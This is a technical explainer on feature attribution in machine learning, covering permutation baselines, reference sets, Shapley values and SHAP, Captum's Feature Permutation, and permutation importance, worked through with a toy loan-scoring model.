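# Permutation-Based Baselines for Feature Attribution and Their Dependence on the Reference Set

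## What does it mean to remove a feature from an input?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a particular input by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. Analysts use them in credit scoring, medical diagnosis and image recognition, mostly because the models used there (deep neural networks, large collections of decision trees) are too complicated to read directly.

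A model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d values, and returns a number f(x), such as a credit score, a price, or the score of one class in a classifier. A feature is a part of the input that the analyst scores as a unit, such as a column of a table, a patch of pixels or a word. This score is the feature's relevance. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) treat "attribution", "relevance" and "contribution" as synonyms in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

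Many attribution methods estimate a feature's relevance by removing it, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 published methods that work this way. They traced the reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with an otherwise equal case where it is absent. The baseline is the value or set of values that stands in for the feature when it is treated as absent.

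A toy model of loan applications makes this concrete. It has two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and it computes

score = 0.3 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

Each additional thousand of income raises the score by 0.01. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 gets 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.7. Real credit models are more complex. For example, Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explain a rejection by a collection of decision trees that predicts default from five features of borrowers at the online lender Lending Club and has no one-line formula. With the toy model, anyone can check the relevances by hand.

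The income term in the formula is 0.6 for this applicant, which is the difference income makes compared with an applicant who earns nothing. Compared with an applicant who earns 40, income accounts for 0.2. The relevance of income therefore depends on the income used for comparison, even though the model's slope of 0.01 is the same for everybody. Ancona and colleagues use a similar example, a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An investor can see from the two multipliers what one more unit of money would bring in each investment, but also needs the amounts invested and a baseline to work out how much each investment contributed to the total.

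### A value in every slot

Income cannot simply be left out, because the formula needs a number in the income slot, as do most trained models. Covert and colleagues start from this point, as do Lundberg and Lee (2017), who observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. If software silently fills the blank before the input reaches the model, it has still replaced income with a value the analyst did not choose.

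Covert and colleagues define feature removal by two conditions on a function F, which takes an input and the set S of features to keep. First, F must give the same result for any two inputs that agree on the features in S, even if their other features differ. Second, when S contains every feature, F should equal the original model f. Some image methods remove a region by blurring it, but this does not fully meet the first condition. A large smooth object such as a mountain survives the blur, so the output still depends on pixels that are supposed to be gone.

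The usual way to build F is by substitution, which keeps the values in S and replaces the rest. When the replacements come from a second input r, Merrick and Taly call the result a composite input. In the loan case, combining the applicant's debt of 10 with someone else's income of 75 gives a composite input.

Any value an analyst substitutes for a feature is itself a possible input value. If the analyst sets income to zero, the model scores a person with no earnings. Black pixels used to cover part of a photograph also appear in photographs of black objects. Ordinary models are not trained to interpret such values as missing, but there are exceptions. The INVASE method, for example, introduces missing values during training and marks them with zeros, so that its model learns to treat a zero as missing.

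Covert and colleagues catalogue fourteen ways of removing a feature. Most of them fit under five headings:

- a fixed value, such as zero, the feature's mean, or grey for a pixel
- random noise, for instance a uniform draw from the feature's range
- the value that the feature has in another real input
- a value predicted from the features that remain
- no value at all, with a second model trained without the feature

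For the applicant with a score of 0.7, replacing income with zero gives it a relevance of 0.6. If the mean income is 40, replacing income with the mean gives 0.2. Using another applicant's income of 75 gives −0.15, because the composite input scores higher than the original. If people with a debt of 10 earn 50 on average, using the income predicted from debt gives 0.1. Each of the four values is correct for a different comparison.

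Retraining differs from the other approaches because it compares the outputs of two models, and the second is not the one the analyst set out to explain. A model trained without income may rely more on debt to compensate. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since some methods need a separate model for every subset of features.

Replacing a feature's value with values from other real inputs requires a set of those inputs, called the reference set. Each member is a reference input. The literature on SHAP (a widely used attribution method, defined below) calls the reference set the background dataset. If there is more than one reference input, the analyst usually averages the outputs over all of them.

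There are two ways to draw from the stock. In marginal replacement, the new income comes from the overall distribution of incomes, whatever the applicant's debt. In conditional replacement, it comes from the distribution of incomes among people with the same debt as the applicant. Let X be a random input, and let "rest" stand for the features outside S. The two versions of F are then

marginal: F = E[ f(values of x in S, values of X in the rest) ]

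conditional: F = E[ f(X), given that X agrees with x on S ]

where E denotes the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, point out that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another. Where they are dependent, marginal replacement can join an income to a debt that no real applicant combines with it. The model then has to extrapolate, which means producing an output for an input unlike any in its training data. Zeros and noise can force it to do the same.

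### One prediction or a whole dataset

In its simplest form, the relevance of feature i for one prediction is

f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Ancona and colleagues use this formula with zero as the replacement and call it Occlusion-1. *Feature Ablation* in Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, accepts any baseline the user supplies. The resulting relevance is signed, and a positive value means that the feature's actual value raised the output compared with the baseline. The calculation does not depend on whether the output was correct.

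To compute permutation importance, an analyst first computes the model's average loss, a measure of its error, over a dataset with known outcomes. The analyst then shuffles one column, so that each row receives some other row's value, and computes the loss again. The rise in loss is that feature's importance, one number for the entire dataset. Seldon's documentation for its explanation library, Alibi, describes it as the degradation of the model when a feature's values are permuted.

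Either quantity can be at or near zero when the other is not. Suppose that income is unrelated to repayment and to debt, but the loan model uses it anyway. The applicant who earns 60 still has an income relevance of 0.2 against the mean, because the model adds 0.01 for each thousand. But the importance of income is close to zero, because shuffling uninformative incomes barely changes the average loss. Conversely, income can be very important over the dataset and have a relevance of exactly zero for an applicant who earns the baseline amount.

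Covert and colleagues also list intermediate methods that measure the loss on a single prediction, which requires the true outcome for that input. They note that averaging one such measure over a dataset yields a known measure of importance. Interpreting any published score therefore requires knowing whether it concerns an output or an error, and one input or many.

### The Shapley value and SHAP

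Replacing one feature at a time works well for the loan model, where the effects of income and debt add up, but less well when features interact. Merrick and Taly discuss a toy hiring model for a moving company that outputs 1 if an applicant is both male and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who is both and a reference input that is neither, replacing either feature alone drops the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a relevance of 1. The relevances sum to 2, although the output changes by only 1 when both features are replaced.

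The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, resolves this by averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. For each order, we start from the reference input, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and measure how much the output changes at each switch. In the hiring model, the first feature switched contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. There are two possible orders, so each feature averages 0.5, and the two averages sum to 1.

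In general, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have replacement values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of the d! possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. There are |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! such orders. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S.

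With a single reference input r, the relevances add up to f(x) − f(r). With a reference set, v(S) is an average over the reference inputs, and the relevances add up to f(x) minus the average output over the set. Merrick and Taly cite the standard result that this formula is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, a player who never contributes gets zero, players who always contribute equally get equal scores, and when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the separate games. The theorem assumes v is already defined, so it doesn't determine how to fill the slots outside S.

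For the loan model, the sum simplifies to a single product. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its actual value and its mean. If the reference set has a mean income of 40 and a mean debt of 15, income's Shapley value is 0.01 × (60 − 40) = 0.2. Debt's is −0.02 × (10 − 15) = 0.1, which is positive because the applicant owes less than average. The average output over the reference set is 0.4, and adding the two Shapley values gives the applicant's output, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

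Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley values computed for a model's prediction. Their definition uses conditional replacement. Because that is hard to compute, they approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into marginal replacement. Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software uses marginal replacement by default. A "SHAP value" in a published analysis may therefore be based on either conditional or marginal replacement.

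Exact computation soon becomes impractical as features are added, since ten features already have 1,024 subsets and more than 3.6 million orders. Captum includes an exact version that runs through every order, but it is recommended only for fewer than about seven features. For larger inputs, analysts sample orders at random.

### Three meanings of "permutation"

A random order is also a permutation, which is one source of a confusion found throughout the software. The term "permutation" has three uses in this area, which differ in what gets shuffled.

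A permutation significance test shuffles the labels and leaves the features unchanged. The *permutation_test_score* function in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, shuffles the outcomes among the rows (for loans, who repaid and who did not) and evaluates the model afresh on each shuffled dataset, 100 times by default. The fraction of shuffled datasets on which the model does at least as well as on the real one is a p-value for the hypothesis that features and outcomes are independent. The test assesses the model's overall predictive score and does not assign relevance to individual features.

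Shapley sampling varies the order of the features. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* draws random orders (25 by default), adds the features to a baseline one by one in each order, and averages the changes in output. If the user supplies no baseline, the function uses zeros, so it may never use a real input other than the one being explained. The permutation explainer in the SHAP library goes through each order forwards and then backwards, which gives exact Shapley values after a single round if features interact at most in pairs. The R function *permshap* does the same under the name "Permutation SHAP". Both can take replacement values from a background dataset, but "permutation" in their names refers to the order of the features.

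A permutation baseline shuffles a feature's values among a set of real inputs, so that one applicant is scored with another applicant's income. Captum's *Feature Permutation* does this within a batch, and it cannot run on a single input because there is no other input to take a value from. In the usual calculation, according to its documentation, the error after the shuffle is subtracted from the error before it. This is permutation importance with the sign reversed, so a feature whose shuffling raises the error gets a negative score. Users can instead compare the model's raw outputs for each input before and after the shuffle. This gives each input its own relevances, though the documentation warns that the result "may or may not provide a meaningful attribution".

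## How is a permutation baseline computed?

An analyst who wants to compute a permutation baseline needs a trained model and a batch of inputs. The model stays as it is throughout. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on every input in the batch and keep the outputs.
2. Pick a feature and shuffle its values across the batch, leaving the other features in place.
3. Run the model on the altered batch.
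4. For each input, subtract the new output from the original output. The difference is the feature's relevance for that input.
5. Put the feature's original values back and return to step 2 with the next feature.

Without step 5, the analyst would be testing the next feature on inputs whose previous feature was still scrambled.

Three loan applicants have incomes of 30, 50 and 70, and the toy model from before scores each one as 0.3 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt. The shuffle might put the incomes in the order 50, 70, 30.

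| Applicant | Debt | Income | Score | Shuffled income | New score | Relevance of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.7 | −0.20 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.2 | +0.40 |

Debt has no effect on the last column, because each applicant keeps the same debt in both runs. The three relevances sum to zero, as they would for any shuffle with a linear model, because shuffling doesn't change the batch's total income. The average signed relevance is therefore always zero, so it can't be used to summarize the batch.

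### Captum's implementation

Captum's *Feature Permutation* follows these steps closely. The code runs the model once on the unchanged batch, then loops over the features and compares each new run with the first. *Feature Ablation* uses the same loop but inserts a fixed baseline (zero by default) instead of shuffled values. Another Captum variant shuffles the activations of a layer inside the network. All of these methods alter a copy, so the user's own data stay intact.

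The inputs in a batch are both the inputs to explain and the reference set, since they supply one another's replacement values. A feature's relevance for the same applicant can therefore differ between batches. When several machines each hold part of the data, Captum may skip a feature because one machine's batch holds fewer than two inputs. The feature's relevance then stays at zero, and a user could wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect.

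By default, Captum treats every number in the input as a separate feature. A feature mask groups features by assigning an integer to each position in the input, and positions with the same integer move together. Suppose a loan table stores employment status in three yes/no columns: employed, self-employed and retired. If the columns share an integer, an applicant receives all three entries from one other applicant. If they don't, Captum shuffles the "retired" column alone and can produce someone who is both employed and retired. Captum reports the whole group's relevance for each of its columns, so adding up the three values would count that relevance three times.

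When a model takes several separate arrays, such as a scan and a table of patient data, a mask may not keep grouped features together. Captum's default code draws a new random order for each array, so parts of a group that spans two arrays can come from different patients, although the documentation says they move together. A user who needs them to stay together has to supply a custom shuffling function.

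Each input gets its own relevances only if the user's function returns one number per input. If the function returns an average loss instead, each feature gets a single relevance for the whole batch.

### Averaging over shuffles

Applicant B earns the average of the three incomes but still got a relevance of −0.20, only because the shuffle happened to give B the highest income. Another shuffle would have given a different number. Captum's *n_samples* setting repeats the calculation with new shuffles and averages the results, but its default is 1, so users who don't change it get the result of a single random shuffle.

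With three applicants there are just six possible orders, and we can list them all.

| Shuffled incomes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, 70, 50 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 50, 30, 70 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 50, 70, 30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| 70, 30, 50 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 70, 50, 30 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Average of all six | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

The averages are what one would expect for incomes that lie 20 below, at, and 20 above the mean.

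Captum's default gives slightly different averages because the code draws again if the random order is the original one (the identity permutation, in the top row). Only five orders remain, and the averages become −0.24, 0 and +0.24. The effect shrinks quickly as the batch grows, because the identity is one order in six for three inputs but one in 40,320 for eight.

Redrawing the identity still leaves one applicant with their own income in three of the five remaining orders. For a batch of any size, a uniformly random shuffle leaves one input in place on average. As the batch grows, the chance that it leaves none in place tends to 1/e, or about 37 percent; *k-Anonymity by Partitions Maximizes Perfect Matchings* (2026) sets out the argument. So most shuffles give at least one input its own value back, and that input gets a relevance of exactly zero in that round. An input can also receive an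 identical value from another input, which is common for yes/no features.

A user can rule out self-replacement by giving Captum a shuffling function that moves every value down the batch by the same random number of places, between 1 and n − 1 for a batch of n inputs. For the three applicants, the two possible shifts give 50, 70, 30 and 70, 30, 50, and the average relevances are −0.30, 0 and +0.30. Applicant A's income has an average relevance of −0.20 if the shuffle may leave everyone in place, −0.24 if it must move someone, and −0.30 if it must move everyone. In a batch of a thousand, the three figures would be almost the same.

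### A separate reference set

Nothing in the method requires the reference inputs to be the ones under explanation. With a separate reference set of K inputs r₁, …, r_K, the relevance of feature j for an input x is

relevanceⱼ(x) = f(x) − (1/K) Σₖ f(x with feature j taken from rₖ)

Let the three applicants above be the reference set, and let x be the applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and a score of 0.7. The composite inputs each have a debt of 10, with incomes of 30, 50 and 70, and they score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean score is 0.6, so the relevance of income is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

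The formula averages the model's outputs, which can give a different result from running the model on an average input. The two agree for the loan model because it is linear. They differ for a rule that outputs 1 for incomes of 60 or more and 0 otherwise. The applicant with an income of 60 gets a 1, and the three composite inputs get 0, 0 and 1, so the relevance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Replacing the income with the reference mean of 50 gives an output of 0 and a relevance of 1.

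Averaging over every permutation of a batch, including the identity, is equivalent to using this formula with the batch as its own reference set, because each input receives each value equally often across the permutations. With a separate reference set, the analyst can explain a single input, the result does not depend on the other inputs in the batch, and repeated runs with the same reference set give the same number because there is no random shuffle.

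Captum's *Feature Permutation* has no argument for a reference set. It inherits its main routine from *Feature Ablation*, which accepts baselines, but it deletes any baselines the user passes without warning. A user who supplies a reference set this way still gets shuffles within the batch. To use a reference set, the user can run *Feature Ablation* once with each of the K reference inputs as the baseline and average the results.

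### From outputs to errors

The version that measures errors came first. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced it for the model of that name, a large collection of decision trees that vote on a classification. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out roughly 37 percent of the rows. These out-of-bag rows serve as a built-in test set for that tree.

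After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the tree's out-of-bag rows, ran those rows down the tree and saved the classifications. He repeated this for every other variable. Once the forest was complete, he took the majority vote for each row with a given variable shuffled and compared it with the true class. The variable's importance was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. The calculation used one forest of 1,000 trees and no separate test data.

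Breiman tested permutation importance on a forest that predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A new forest that used only this vote had a test error of 4.3 percent, about the same as a forest that used all 16, so in this case a variable with high permutation importance was nearly sufficient on its own.

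When Breiman applied permutation importance to diabetes data, variable 2 ranked highest, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for a forest trained on all variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4 percent. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest uses them about equally often, and shuffling either one increases the error by the same amount. But a new forest that already has one of them gains nothing from the other. Permutation importance measures how much a given model relies on a variable, and a model retrained without that variable may perform just as well.

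According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial implementation of random forests, Breiman and Cutler concluded in 2003 that misclassification was too volatile a loss when there were many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the model gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. The margin can reflect a drop in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same.

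For a model of any kind, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write permutation importance as

importanceⱼ = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j taken from row π(i))) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here L is the loss, yᵢ is the true outcome for row i, and π is a random permutation of the row numbers. Dividing by the number of rows gives the rise in average loss.

Suppose the loan score predicts the share of a loan that the borrower will pay back, and that applicants A, B and C paid back 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 of their loans. Their scores were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so the squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, with a mean of 0.0067. Shuffling the incomes to 50, 70 and 30 changes the squared errors to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.0867. The importance of income is the difference between the two means, 0.08.

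Captum reverses the sign, so it would report −0.08 for the same shuffle, and a user who sorts features from highest to lowest score would find the most important ones at the bottom. If the user's function returns a measure that is higher for better models, such as accuracy, important features get positive scores instead.

If the shuffle had been 50, 30, 70, the importance would have been zero. Applicants A and B swap incomes, and their new scores of 0.7 and 0.4 miss the outcomes by 0.1 each, just as the original scores did. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019, replaced the single random shuffle with an average over all pairs of rows:

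switched loss = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σₖ≠ᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j taken from row k))

They shuffle the inputs to the model as a whole, whereas Breiman shuffled the inputs to each tree, so the measure works for any model. They call the ratio of the switched loss to the original loss model reliance. A ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature carries no information, and a ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model assumes a positive relationship that is in fact negative. The three applicants form six ordered pairs, with a mean squared error of 0.0667, so model reliance is 10 and the difference between the two losses is 0.06.

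The sum leaves out k = i, where a row would receive its own value. Fisher and colleagues show that this omission is necessary for an unbiased estimate, one that equals the true switched loss on average over repeated samples. Seldon's *PermutationImportance* illustrates why with a shuffle of four rows that swaps only the last two. The first two rows are unchanged, so their errors stay low and pull the average down. Under random shuffling, each row keeps its own value with probability 1/n, so the expected rise in loss is (n − 1)/n times the unbiased figure. For the three applicants, it is two thirds of 0.06, or 0.04. The shortfall is only 0.1% with a thousand rows, but 12.5% with a batch of eight images.

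Excluding these pairs also makes the estimate a U-statistic, a type of average over all pairs (or larger groups) in a sample. Statisticians have studied U-statistics since the 1940s, and established results give the estimate's approximate distribution and bounds on its error. Fisher and colleagues also mention Datta and colleagues (2016), who permute features and measure how much the predictions change, whether or not the loss changes. Their measure is closer to the relevances in the loan tables above.

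### What each variant costs

Running the model takes nearly all the computing time, so we can measure the computation by the number of inputs the model processes. Let n be the number of inputs to explain and d the number of features.

| Variant | Model evaluations | For n = 1,000 and d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle per feature | n + nd | 6,000 |
| R shuffles per feature, R = 25 | n + Rnd | 126,000 |
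| Separate reference set, K = 100 | n + Knd | 501,000 |
| All pairs | n + n(n − 1)d | 4,996,000 |

Captum runs the model on somewhat more inputs for repeated shuffles, 150,000 in this example, because it reruns the unchanged batch for every sample. It can process several features in one call, which reduces the number of calls but not the number of inputs the model has to score.

The number of evaluations needed to use all pairs grows with the square of n. Ten thousand inputs would need about 500 million evaluations, which is feasible for a small tree model but impractical for a large neural network. Fisher and colleagues therefore offer an estimate that needs less computation. It splits the data in half and exchanges the feature's values between the halves, row by row. No row can receive its own value, so the estimate is still unbiased, and it needs no more evaluations than a single shuffle.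 However, it varies more than the all-pairs estimate because it uses far fewer pairs.

Seldon's software offers both versions. Its "exact" method uses all pairs, and its "estimate" method repeats the split and reports a standard deviation. According to the documentation, the estimate does not converge to the exact value for some measures, however many times the split is repeated. This is probably because measures such as the F1 score are not simple averages over rows, so the average of many F1 scores differs from one F1 score computed on all pairs.

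Repeated shuffling is a reasonable default for most models. Its average approaches the all-pairs result, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n, and the analyst can stop once the average stabilizes. Using all pairs removes the randomness of the shuffle, but the results still depend on which n inputs were sampled.

### The expected importance in a linear model

For linear models there is a formula for the value that repeated shuffling approaches. Suppose an analyst fits the model by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, and computes permutation importance with squared error on the same data. Hooker and Mentch prove that its average over all permutations is

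E[importanceⱼ] = 2 bⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where bⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean.

The proof also shows how importance relates to relevance. For any model, shuffling raises the squared error of one input by

relevance² + 2 × residual × relevance

where the residual is the true outcome minus the original output. Least squares makes the residuals sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term, summed over the inputs, averages out to zero over the permutations. What remains is the squared relevance, which in a linear model is bⱼ² times the squared gap between the input's own value and the value it received. Both of those values vary around the mean, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. Replacing every value with the mean would give half as much.

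For the three incomes, the squared deviations from the mean are 400, 0 and 400. With a coefficient of 0.01, the formula gives 2 × 0.0001 × 800 = 0.16, and the squared relevances in the table of six shuffles also average 0.16 per shuffle. But the summed squared error rises by only 0.12 on average, because the toy model is not a least-squares fit to these applicants. Applicant A paid back 0.1 more than the model predicted and has an average relevance of −0.20, so the second term contributes 2 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.04.

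Under these conditions, permutation importance ranks features by the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. Doubling a coefficient quadruples the importance, but switching a feature's units from dollars to thousands of dollars does not change it, because the coefficient adjusts. The formula does not include correlations between features, though Hooker and Mentch found that these correlations do affect permutation importance in random forests and neural networks. Fisher and colleagues derive a more general formula for linear models with any coefficients, fitted or not, which uses the feature's covariances with the outcome and with the other features. They also show that, for linear models, the computation needed for the all-pairs calculation grows only in proportion to n.

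## Why are values from real inputs more realistic than zeros or noise?

Shuffling reorders a column's values without changing them, so the column keeps its mean, variance, minimum, maximum and the share of rows in each category. If 30 percent of applicants own a home, 30 percent of the shuffled values are still "yes". Each replacement value comes from a real input, so it lies in the possible range, has the right unit and belongs to an existing category. If the replacements come from a separate reference set, they follow that set's frequencies, which match the population's only if the set is representative.

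The argument for a permutation baseline is that its replacement values are realistic, and a model's output is most dependable for inputs that resemble its training data. If the reference set comes from the same population as the training data, each replacement value, taken alone, could have appeared in training. This is not guaranteed for zeros, means or noise.

| Feature | Zero | Mean | Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread | Shuffled value |
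|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | impossible in a living patient | usually plausible | usually plausible | another patient's pressure |
| Number of children | plausible | often a fraction | often negative, almost never whole | a whole number, zero or more |
| Home owner (no = 0, yes = 1) | "no" | 0.3, which is neither answer | neither answer | "no" or "yes" |
| Region, coded 1 to 4 | no such region | usually between two regions | between regions or outside the codes | one of the four regions |

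Suppose the number of children has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation is negative about 20 percent of the time. Rounding makes every draw a whole number, but about 11 percent are still −1 or lower. Uniform noise stays within the observed range but produces values with the wrong frequencies. If nearly all incomes lie between 20 and 100 and one applicant earns 1,000, 90 percent of uniform draws between 0 and 1,000 exceed 100.

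Models usually produce an output even when an input value is unrealistic. If the lowest blood pressure threshold in a decision tree is 100, the tree gives the same output for a pressure of zero as for a pressure of 95, so a zero baseline acts as a low-pressure baseline. If a tree splits home ownership at 0.5, a mean of 0.3 follows the "no" branch, so using the mean as the baseline has the same effect as using "no".

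A distant baseline can also hide the differences between inputs. In a linear model with a coefficient b for blood pressure, patients with pressures of 120 and 150 get relevances of 120b and 150b against a baseline of zero. Against a typical pressure of 130, they get −10b and 20b, which shows that the first patient is below the norm and the second is above it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in gradient-based methods, where the distance to a baseline far from the data dominates the relevances and inputs from different classes get similar ones.

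Shuffling a column also preserves its errors. Some tables store a code such as −9 where a measurement is missing, and shuffling moves that code into other rows as if it were a measurement. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) handled such codes in a home-equity credit dataset by dropping features and rows and filling in some of the values.

### The blind spot of a fixed baseline

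If a feature already has the baseline value, replacing it doesn't change the input, so its relevance is exactly zero for any model. Its Shapley value is also zero, because switching the feature from the reference value to the actual value leaves every composite input unchanged.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, examined this problem for Integrated Gradients. This method moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and computes

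relevanceᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of f with respect to feature i along the line

The first factor is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no relevance even if they make up much of the object, as they do in a killer whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The article's medical example is a patient with a blood sugar level of zero. That level would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it contributes nothing to the patient's predicted risk.

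Sturmfels and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for a 0 to white for a 9. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner. Against a black baseline, the formula gives the corner of every 0 a relevance of zero, even though the black corner identifies the digit.

One possible remedy is to set each pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is further from its value, so that no pixel can equal its baseline. But this baseline still contains a lot of information about the original image, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information. A single image of random noise also has blind spots, at the pixels where the noise happens to be close to the input.

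Averaging over many baselines removes these accidental blind spots. Expected Gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training data. The altered training digits have corners of all ten brightness levels, so a black corner differs from most of them.

Averaging over the loan applicants with incomes of 30, 50 and 70 recovers an effect that a mean baseline misses. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes between 40 and 60 and 0 otherwise, and an applicant earns 50. Income has a relevance of zero against the mean income of 50. Against the three applicants, the model outputs 0, 1 and 0 for the composite inputs, so the relevance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

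In the linear loan model, the attribution to the same applicant's income still averages zero, as it did over the six shuffles, and it would for any reference set with a mean income of 50. The zero correctly shows that the applicant's income equals the reference average, but it doesn't show that the model ignores income.

For a yes/no feature, averaging over the reference inputs splits the effect between the two answers. Suppose owning a home adds 0.1 to the score and 30 percent of the reference inputs are from homeowners. The feature's attribution is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for an owner and −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03 for a non-owner. With a fixed baseline of "no", it is 0.1 for an owner and 0 for a non-owner.

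### Three levels of realism

Replacement values can be realistic in three senses, each more demanding than the last:

- **A plausible single value.** Some real input had this value for this feature.
- **A plausible group of values.** One real input had all the replaced values together.
- **A plausible whole input.** The replaced values also fit the values that stayed in place.

Shuffling a single feature guarantees that its new value is plausible alone, but not in combination with the other features. Suppose an applicant is 24 and has spent two years in their job, while a reference input describes a 58-year-old with 30 years in theirs. Replacing only the years in the job produces a 24-year-old with 30 years of service. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that marginal replacement can create such combinations whenever features are correlated.

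If the analyst replaces age and years in the job as a group, both values come from one person, as do the values in the employment columns that share an integer in a feature mask. The pair can still clash with the applicant's unchanged features, such as a student account.

The distinction matters most for Shapley values, which replace many features at once. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat the options as separate formulations. Their "marginal" version draws all the replaced values jointly, while their "joint-marginal" version, despite its name, draws each value independently. Their "conditional" version is meant to keep the whole input plausible.

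When every feature comes from the same reference input, the composite is that input, so it is realistic. A Shapley calculation with real reference inputs therefore starts and ends at real inputs, although it may evaluate impossible ones in between. With a baseline of zeros, the calculation starts from an applicant with no income, no debt and an age of zero.

### When a fixed value is the better choice

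Zero is a realistic value for many features. A spam filter might count how often each of 50,000 words occurs in an email, and nearly all of those counts are zero. Replacing a word's count with zero then compares the email to one without that word, which is the comparison most users want.

Suppose that 2 percent of emails contain a certain word and that its presence adds 0.5 to the spam score. In an email with the word, the word gets a relevance of 0.5 against a baseline of zero and 0.49 against a large reference set, so the choice hardly matters. In an email without the word, it gets 0 against zero and −0.01 against the reference set. Small negative scores like this for thousands of absent words clutter the explanation. A baseline of zero works better here because it gives relevance only to words in the email.

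Whether zero is harmless depends on what the feature measures. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on neural networks that model physical systems, contrasts a heat simulation, where zero means no heat, with a simulation of fluid moving through porous material, where zero permeability in a cell blocks the flow through it. The paper recommends using the mean when zero is not an admissible value.

A model may also have been trained to treat a special value as missing, as in the INVASE method. This marker is ordinary input for that model, even if it would be meaningless to another. Replacing a feature with the marker measures what the model does without that information, which a value from another person cannot do.

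Results from fixed baselines are also easy to reproduce. Two analysts who use zeros get the same relevances without sharing data or a random seed, and the calculation needs only one reference input. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, timed Shapley calculations for a model of house prices in King County, Washington. Explaining one home took 0.08 seconds with zeros and 1.83 seconds with marginal replacement from the training data.

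Xu and colleagues also object that averaging hides what a home is being compared with. In one of their examples, marginal replacement gave a floor area of 1,360 square feet a relevance of −$97,000, but the result did not show which floor area would have counted as neutral. They prefer to use a single real home as the baseline, chosen for its similarity to the home being explained. In their example, the home is 430 square feet smaller than the baseline home, which lowers its predicted price by $27,000. Such a baseline is both fixed and realistic. It still has the blind spot, but they consider this a benefit because comparing two homes in the same neighbourhood removes location from the explanation.

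Morasso and colleagues argue instead that a neutral baseline should lie on the model's decision boundary, where the model scores both classes equally. If a lender approves loan scores above 0.5, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 could be a baseline, because the toy model scores that applicant at exactly 0.5. Shapley values against this baseline would add up to the difference between the explained applicant's score and the approval threshold. The average score of a reference set of typical applicants may be far from the threshold, even if every member is realistic.

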